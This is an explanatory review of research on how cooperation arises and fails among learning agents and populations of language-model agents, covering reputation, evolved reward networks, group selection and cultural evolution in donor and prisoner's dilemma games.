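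Son and colleagues also fixed each agent's possible partners in advance by placing agents on a network and matching neighbours at random. In most random networks where more than a fifth of all possible pairs were connected, the agents ended in complete mutual defection. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks. An agent with few neighbours soon meets the same one again, so it is more likely to retaliate against the agent that provoked it.

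### Reputation

In a large population, two agents may never meet again, but others can hear how each behaved. Suppose that donors help everyone except known defectors, and that a donor knows a defector's record with probability $q$. A rare defector earns $b(1-q)$, while the cooperators around it earn $b-c$. The cooperators earn more if $qb>c$. Knowledge of past behavior can therefore replace assortment, even when pairs form at random, because cooperators receive more help than defectors without meeting one another more often.

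This calculation assumes that donors already know whom to refuse. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn that too. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a game, a small neural network combines these scores with those of the agent's neighbours in a gossip network, and the policy uses the result to decide whether to cooperate. Another neural network then revises the partner's score using their last two encounters. The policy and both neural networks train on the agent's own payoffs, and nobody tells the agents that a high score is good.

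The game was a donation game with $b=0.5$ and $c=0.3$. By the formula above, donors would have to recognise defectors more than 60% of the time. The gossip networks were scale-free, meaning that a few agents had many connections and most had few. These are the results after 30,000 training steps:

| Agents | Steps per episode | Average number of links between two agents | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
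| 10 | 50 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.726 |
| 30 | 150 | 2.4–2.6 | 0.398 |
| 60 | 300 | 2.9–3.1 | 0.336 |

The average payoff in this game is proportional to cooperation, so agents in the largest population earned less than half as much as those in the smallest. Song and colleagues lengthened the episodes for larger populations so that each pair still met about five times. They speculate that gossip takes longer to cross a larger network, so agents act on out-of-date scores. A simpler possibility is that the larger populations hadn't finished learning. If a training step is a step of play, ten agents completed 600 episodes and sixty agents only 100. Training the larger populations for longer would help separate the two explanations.

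Even with ten agents, cooperation fell from 0.726 to 0.47 when agents could manipulate the scores they shared. It was 0.38 when every agent began each episode with the highest possible reputation instead of a neutral one, perhaps because scores could then only fall. Agents cooperated less without gossip, and not at all without the network that learned from direct encounters.

The agents also learned a strange norm when everyone could gossip with everyone else. An agent's score fell by about 1 when it received help and rose by about 1 when its partner refused to help. Donors helped agents with scores above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two agents who start at 0 therefore help each other, fall to −1, refuse each other, return to 0, and repeat the cycle. They average 0.1 per round, half the payoff from constant cooperation.

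Song and colleagues call this norm an equilibrium because a single defection brings no advantage. The defector gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3 when it next has to help, for the same total of 0.2. But an agent that never helps does better. Its score falls to −1 when it receives help and recovers when its partner refuses, so by these rules it would receive help every second round and average 0.25. If agents copied one another's strategies, defection would spread. The norm is better evidence that learners can coordinate on using a score than that reputation protects them from defectors.

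### Evolving reward functions

The methods so far change whom agents meet or what they know, but each agent still learns or spreads according to its own payoff. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) changed what selection acts on. Each agent had a policy network, which learned by reinforcement within the agent's lifetime, and a much smaller reward network, which added a bonus or penalty to the game's reward based on how much each player had recently earned. Over a longer timescale, the program copied and mutated the reward networks according to their results.

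The population had 50 agents, who played in groups of five. One game, Cleanup, was a version of the river-cleaning game, in which cleaning earns the cleaner nothing. The other, Harvest, was a version of the orchard game. Wang and colleagues compared random matching with assortative matching, in which the program ranked agents by their recent cooperativeness and grouped those of similar rank. These were the total rewards of the five players:

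| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| Assortative | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The successful groups did about as well as agents in earlier work whose designers had built in a dislike of unequal rewards.

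Assortative matching failed without reward networks, probably because an agent that cleans the river gets better partners only in the next episode, while it learns only from rewards in the current one. Reward networks persist across episodes, so selection can favour those that lead to better partners. With random matching, however, a reward network that makes its owner clean the river mostly benefits the other four players, and selection removes it.

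In the shared condition, all five players in an episode received the same reward network, and its fitness was the group's total reward. Their policy networks still differed, and the program copied those according to individual reward. Sharing makes assortment complete for one part of the agent, because every player in an episode has the same reward network. Any preference that raises the total then also raises the average reward of the players that have it, so the condition $\alpha b>c$ becomes $b>c$.

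The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to be rewarded when other players were. In Harvest, the networks evolved two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because an agent simply rewarded for others' earnings would also have been rewarded when they overpicked. A designer might not have guessed this difference, which favors evolving such preferences over writing them by hand. But the reward networks require every player's earnings as input, and competing agents may not reveal theirs.

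### The costs of selecting groups

A group's score says little about any one member. Suppose a program forms groups of $n$ agents at random and copies whole groups in proportion to their total payoff in the donation game. The covariance that drives cooperation upwards is

$$\frac{(b-c)\,x(1-x)}{n}.$$

With $b=3$, $c=1$ and half the population cooperating, the covariance between an agent's cooperation and its group's average payoff is 0.1 for random groups of five and 0.01 for random groups of fifty. It is smaller for large groups because they all contain nearly the same mixture of cooperators and defectors. Scoring groups instead of individuals also leaves fewer scores to compare, since fifty agents make only ten separate groups of five.

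Free riders also survive inside groups with high average payoffs. If four cooperators and a defector all play one another, each cooperator averages 1.25 per game and the defector averages 3. The group averages 1.6, more than most mixed groups, so copying the whole group copies the defector too. If the program also copies individuals within groups, the defector's strategy spreads within its group.

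Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks avoid part of this problem, since no player in a group can have a more selfish reward function than the others. But the players' policies still compete on individual reward. In Cleanup, players' individual rewards were less equal than in Harvest, even when the group did well. Some players may have cleaned while others collected apples, which could be a useful division of labour or free riding.

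Assortment can also lead agents to cooperate only within their own group. Suppose a population is split into two equally large groups with different labels, and agents help only those who share their label. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and random meetings, the average payoff is 1, half of what it would be if everyone helped everyone. With ten equal groups it is 0.2. Selection doesn't end this favoritism, because an agent that begins to help outsiders loses $c$ each time and gets nothing back from them. But a defector that imitates a group's label receives help from the whole group.

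A program that matches agents by how cooperative they are needs a measure of cooperation that is hard to fake. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues counted the steps that an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they ranked an agent as more cooperative if it earned less than the others, so an agent that was simply bad at harvesting would also rank as cooperative.

Agents trained only among cooperators may have the opposite weakness and help anyone. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards behaved this way, and greedy agents could exploit them.

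### Selection among learning rules

Selection can also act on how agents learn, even when they meet at random and are not scored as groups. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two learning rules in pairs that stay together. At each step, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. Under the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, a learner mostly accepts changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and changes that narrow the gap between their payoffs when they don't.

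In the repeated donation game with $b=2$ and $c=1$, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one player was a team learner, most pairs cooperated. Under initial mutual defection, both players earn the same, so the team learner tries to raise their total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. Some changes to its strategy make its cooperation depend on whether its partner cooperates. Once it reciprocates enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

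Both aims are necessary, because a learner that optimized only for the total cooperated unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that optimized only for equality often reached equally low payoffs for both. Like the reward networks, the rule also requires each learner to have access to its partner's payoffs.

People also seem to care about equality. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants didn't know their opponent was a computer program. Cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against both a generous program and an extortionate one. Their cooperation rose from about 31% to 85% against the generous program but stayed near a third against the extortionate one, which purely selfish learning doesn't explain.

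McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules spread according to their payoffs, using the replicator equation. The outcome depended on how long agents learned before selection acted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over, because a team learner loses payoff by cooperating before its partner has learned to reciprocate. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. Beyond about 60, team learning spread even from an initial share of one in a thousand.

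Selfish learning also survived in some other games, such as the battle of the sexes, where selfish pairs already reach the highest average payoff but may divide it unfairly. Replicator dynamics depend only on each rule's average payoff, so dividing it more fairly gives team learners no advantage. In the donation game, how long agents learn before selection matters most. A developer who compares learning rules after only a few updates will keep the selfish one, even though a population of team learners would get a higher average payoff.

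## What happens over generations of language-model agents?

Selection can also act on written strategies, because a language-model agent's behavior depends on its prompt as well as its weights. A program can leave the weights unchanged and have each agent write a strategy in plain language and play by it. The program then ranks the agents by payoff, removes the worst, and shows the survivors' strategies to newcomers before they write their own.

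A newcomer rarely copies a strategy word for word. A population can therefore become more cooperative through selection, because cooperative agents survive more often, or without it, because the model writes strategies that are more cooperative than the ones it has read.

### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated generations of agents using models that are now old. All agents in a population use the same model. In each generation, twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. A donor can give up any share of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't return a gift to its donor. But a donor sees what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what share the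 receiver of that gift had given before that, and the same information one step further back. The six richest agents survive into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores.

Recipients can pass on what they receive, so small differences in generosity have large effects on final resources. If every donor gives 44% of its resources, agents finish with about 240 units on average. At 54% they finish with about 550, and at 100% with 30,720. Populations therefore differ more in average resources than in behaviour.

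Over ten generations, average resources rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable gain, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. GPT-4o's resources fell slightly in all five runs. Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity, as in a stag hunt, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

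In another set of runs, donors could also punish recipients by spending one unit to take away two. Average resources rose substantially for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which destroyed a lot of wealth. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, a handful of times across all five runs. Those few punishments can't explain much of Claude's gain, so either the threat of punishment was enough or these runs happened to start well.

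### Survival or rewriting?

The Price equation separates the two possible causes. Its selection term depends on whether generous agents survive more often, and its other term depends on whether newcomers are more generous than the survivors they learned from. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of the ten generations, which is close to what chance would produce. This happened in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less so.

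Vallinder and Hughes say that the effect of selection appears quite weak, and that they haven't ruled out a bias in how the models rewrite strategies. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) contrasts copying numerical parameters with adaptation by language models, which depends on the model's built-in tendencies and the prompt's wording. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) attributes all the cooperation and aggression in its simulations to the model's earlier training.

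A simple control is to remove agents at random and keep everything else the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included this control, although its agents solved arithmetic problems instead of playing a cooperation game. Each population had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned 100 units per answer and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A newcomer then received a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. Agents paid 500 units per wrong answer in one market and one unit per output token in the other. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told about these rules.

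| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines and by 29 points when removal was random. The change under random removal wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, so its size is uncertain, but up to half of the improvement with fines may have come from the rewriting model's tendency to write careful instructions. Selection also contributed, because final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than with random removal. In the market that charged for tokens, selection reversed the drift seen under random removal.

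An agent's earnings in these markets don't depend on what the others do, so the setting is close to the fixed-fitness case of Fisher's theorem. Average payoff rose in both markets, from about −215 to 70 units per round with fines and from about −209 to −60 with token charges. The agents charged for tokens came to lose less by giving quick, mostly wrong answers. The surviving prompts included instructions to show no reasoning.

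Vallinder and Hughes did not test a population whose survivors were chosen at random, so their results show that Claude's populations became more cooperative but not that selection caused the change. Running the donor game with six random survivors per generation would show how much of the change depends on selection.

### Selection among strategies written in advance

Another way to isolate selection is to stop rewriting the strategies. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and turned them into computer programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each population had 12 agents. Every agent inherited an attitude and, for each match, drew a random strategy written with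 that attitude. At each step, a copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, replaced a random agent, until all had the same attitude.

Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share, which gives an exact baseline. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents took over. Three columns use a direct description of the game, and the one headed "disguised game" presents it as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed:

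| Model | Equal start | Equal start, disguised game | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No selection* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 14 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 22 | 52 |

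From an equal start, selection worked against aggression in every model. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies, for example, two aggressive ones playing each other earn 1.00 each per round, two cooperative ones earn 2.98 each, and one of each kind earn about 1.89 each. Cooperative strategies therefore earn more than aggressive ones in any mixture. Their opponents also earn more, so the average payoff rises as selection favors cooperation.

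GPT-4o's aggressive strategies were more effective. They earned 1.81 against each other, while cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. Based on these payoffs, all three attitudes earn almost the same total in a population of eight aggressive agents and four others. Aggression then took over in 66% of runs, as it would have without selection.

The models' cooperative habits matter even here, because their neutral strategies mostly cooperate. Those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with each other in every round. A population that starts with equal shares of the three attitudes is therefore closer to two thirds cooperators, and once the aggressive agents are gone, selection barely favors either the cooperative or the neutral ones. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, but the low rate of aggressive takeovers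 is better evidence.

Disguising the game made aggression more successful in all four newer models, most of all in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from familiarity with the textbook game. But the disguise was incomplete, because each model learned the actual rules before finalising its strategy. Willis and colleagues also noticed that the earlier models seemed to recognise the game's structure despite the disguise.

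Errors weakened selection against aggression. With an aggressive majority and errors, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs across all prompts, close to the baseline of 67%. Zúñiga Bolívar says that two of the twelve combinations exceeded the baseline, but his table shows three. He also reports 500 runs per condition, but a total he gives elsewhere implies 100. With 100 runs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's fall from 67% to 12% would be clear with either number of runs.

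An aggressive takeover isn't always bad for the average payoff. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over in 59% of runs that began with an aggressive majority and no errors, up from 12%. But the revised aggressive strategies cooperated more, so they earned 2.43 against each other instead of 1.00. The takeover rate alone would make the result look much worse than it was.

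### Mixed populations and larger groups

The populations described so far each contained only one model. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) mixed models from Google and OpenAI with ten classic strategies, two copies of each. The models chose every move themselves after seeing the match so far. After each of five phases, the program adjusted the number of agents of each type according to the square of that type's relative score.

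The chance that a match ended after each round mattered most. If this chance is 25%, always cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 12 points on average, and always defecting earns 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the short matches and cooperated in only 2% of moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96%. Gemini grew from two agents to 16 of the 24, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting. Such a population earns close to 1 point per move, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

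When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the newer models' population didn't change. This is weak evidence of a balance between strategies, because the program rounded to whole agents, and a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once. Mixed populations can favour cooperative models when the rules support cooperation. In *CoopEval* (2026), when games had added mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, replicator dynamics reduced the shares of GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, which occasionally defected.

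*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and each had written 512 strategies per attitude for each game. Users compared payoffs with randomly chosen users and were more likely to copy those who had earned more, while rare mutations kept every option available.

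Agents played 20 rounds in random groups and saw only how many others had cooperated. In the public goods game, the program doubles contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, heavy harvesting destroys future harvests. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest:

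| Game | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Mutation between the two attitudes is symmetric, so without selection each would average 50%. Selection therefore worked against the collective attitude in five of the six cases, including the public goods game in groups of four. The result in the sixth case had more to do with the model than with the attitude. Gemini's strategies made up 84% of that population and were split almost evenly between collective and selfish, and small groups of Gemini agents managed the resource well with any mixture of the two.

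In the public goods game with 64-player groups, 65% of users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish attitude. When Willis and colleagues tested each model separately, groups that mostly used these strategies had nearly the lowest possible welfare. So the strategy that spread best was also one of the worst for the group when everyone used it, as with defection in the donation game.

Small groups may get better results because each agent has more influence in them. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, and its choice is also more likely to affect whether others continue to contribute. Willis and colleagues instead credit group selection, since a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective agents. That explanation is less likely because, with random grouping, a selfish agent has the same chance as a collective agent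 of getting three collective partners.

This may also explain why GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies resisted aggression in pairs but not in large groups. Retaliation in a long two-player match hurts only the defector, but withholding a contribution in a group of 64 hurts everyone and barely affects the defector.

### Could a defector invade?

One of the strategies Vallinder and Hughes print suggests where a population that has become cooperative might be vulnerable to a defector, though they didn't test this by adding one. A tenth-generation Claude agent starts by giving 62%. After that, it gives a weighted average of the last three donations it sees plus 19 percentage points, up to 89%. A recipient that gave nothing in the previous round still gets 25%.

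Under this rule, agents that punish free riders are also penalized. An agent that gives a free rider only 25% looks stingy to its next partner, which follows the same rule and gives it about 42% instead of up to 89%. Vallinder and Hughes point out that under stable reputation norms, donors are not penalized for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Without that exception, agents that help everyone can do better than those that punish, and as they become more common, defectors can spread too, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

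Agents could also gain by giving nothing at the end of the game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a donor game of fixed length. Each generation plays two 12-round games, and each agent is a donor in the last round of one of them. If every agent gives half of its resources each round, agents average about 394 units over the two games. An agent that kept everything in the last round would average about 500, and no later partner would see what it had done. The agents don't know how long the game lasts, but their prompts include the round number, so a strategy could contain this rule by chance and spread. Each run produces only 54 new agents after the first generation, which may be too few for such a rule to appear.
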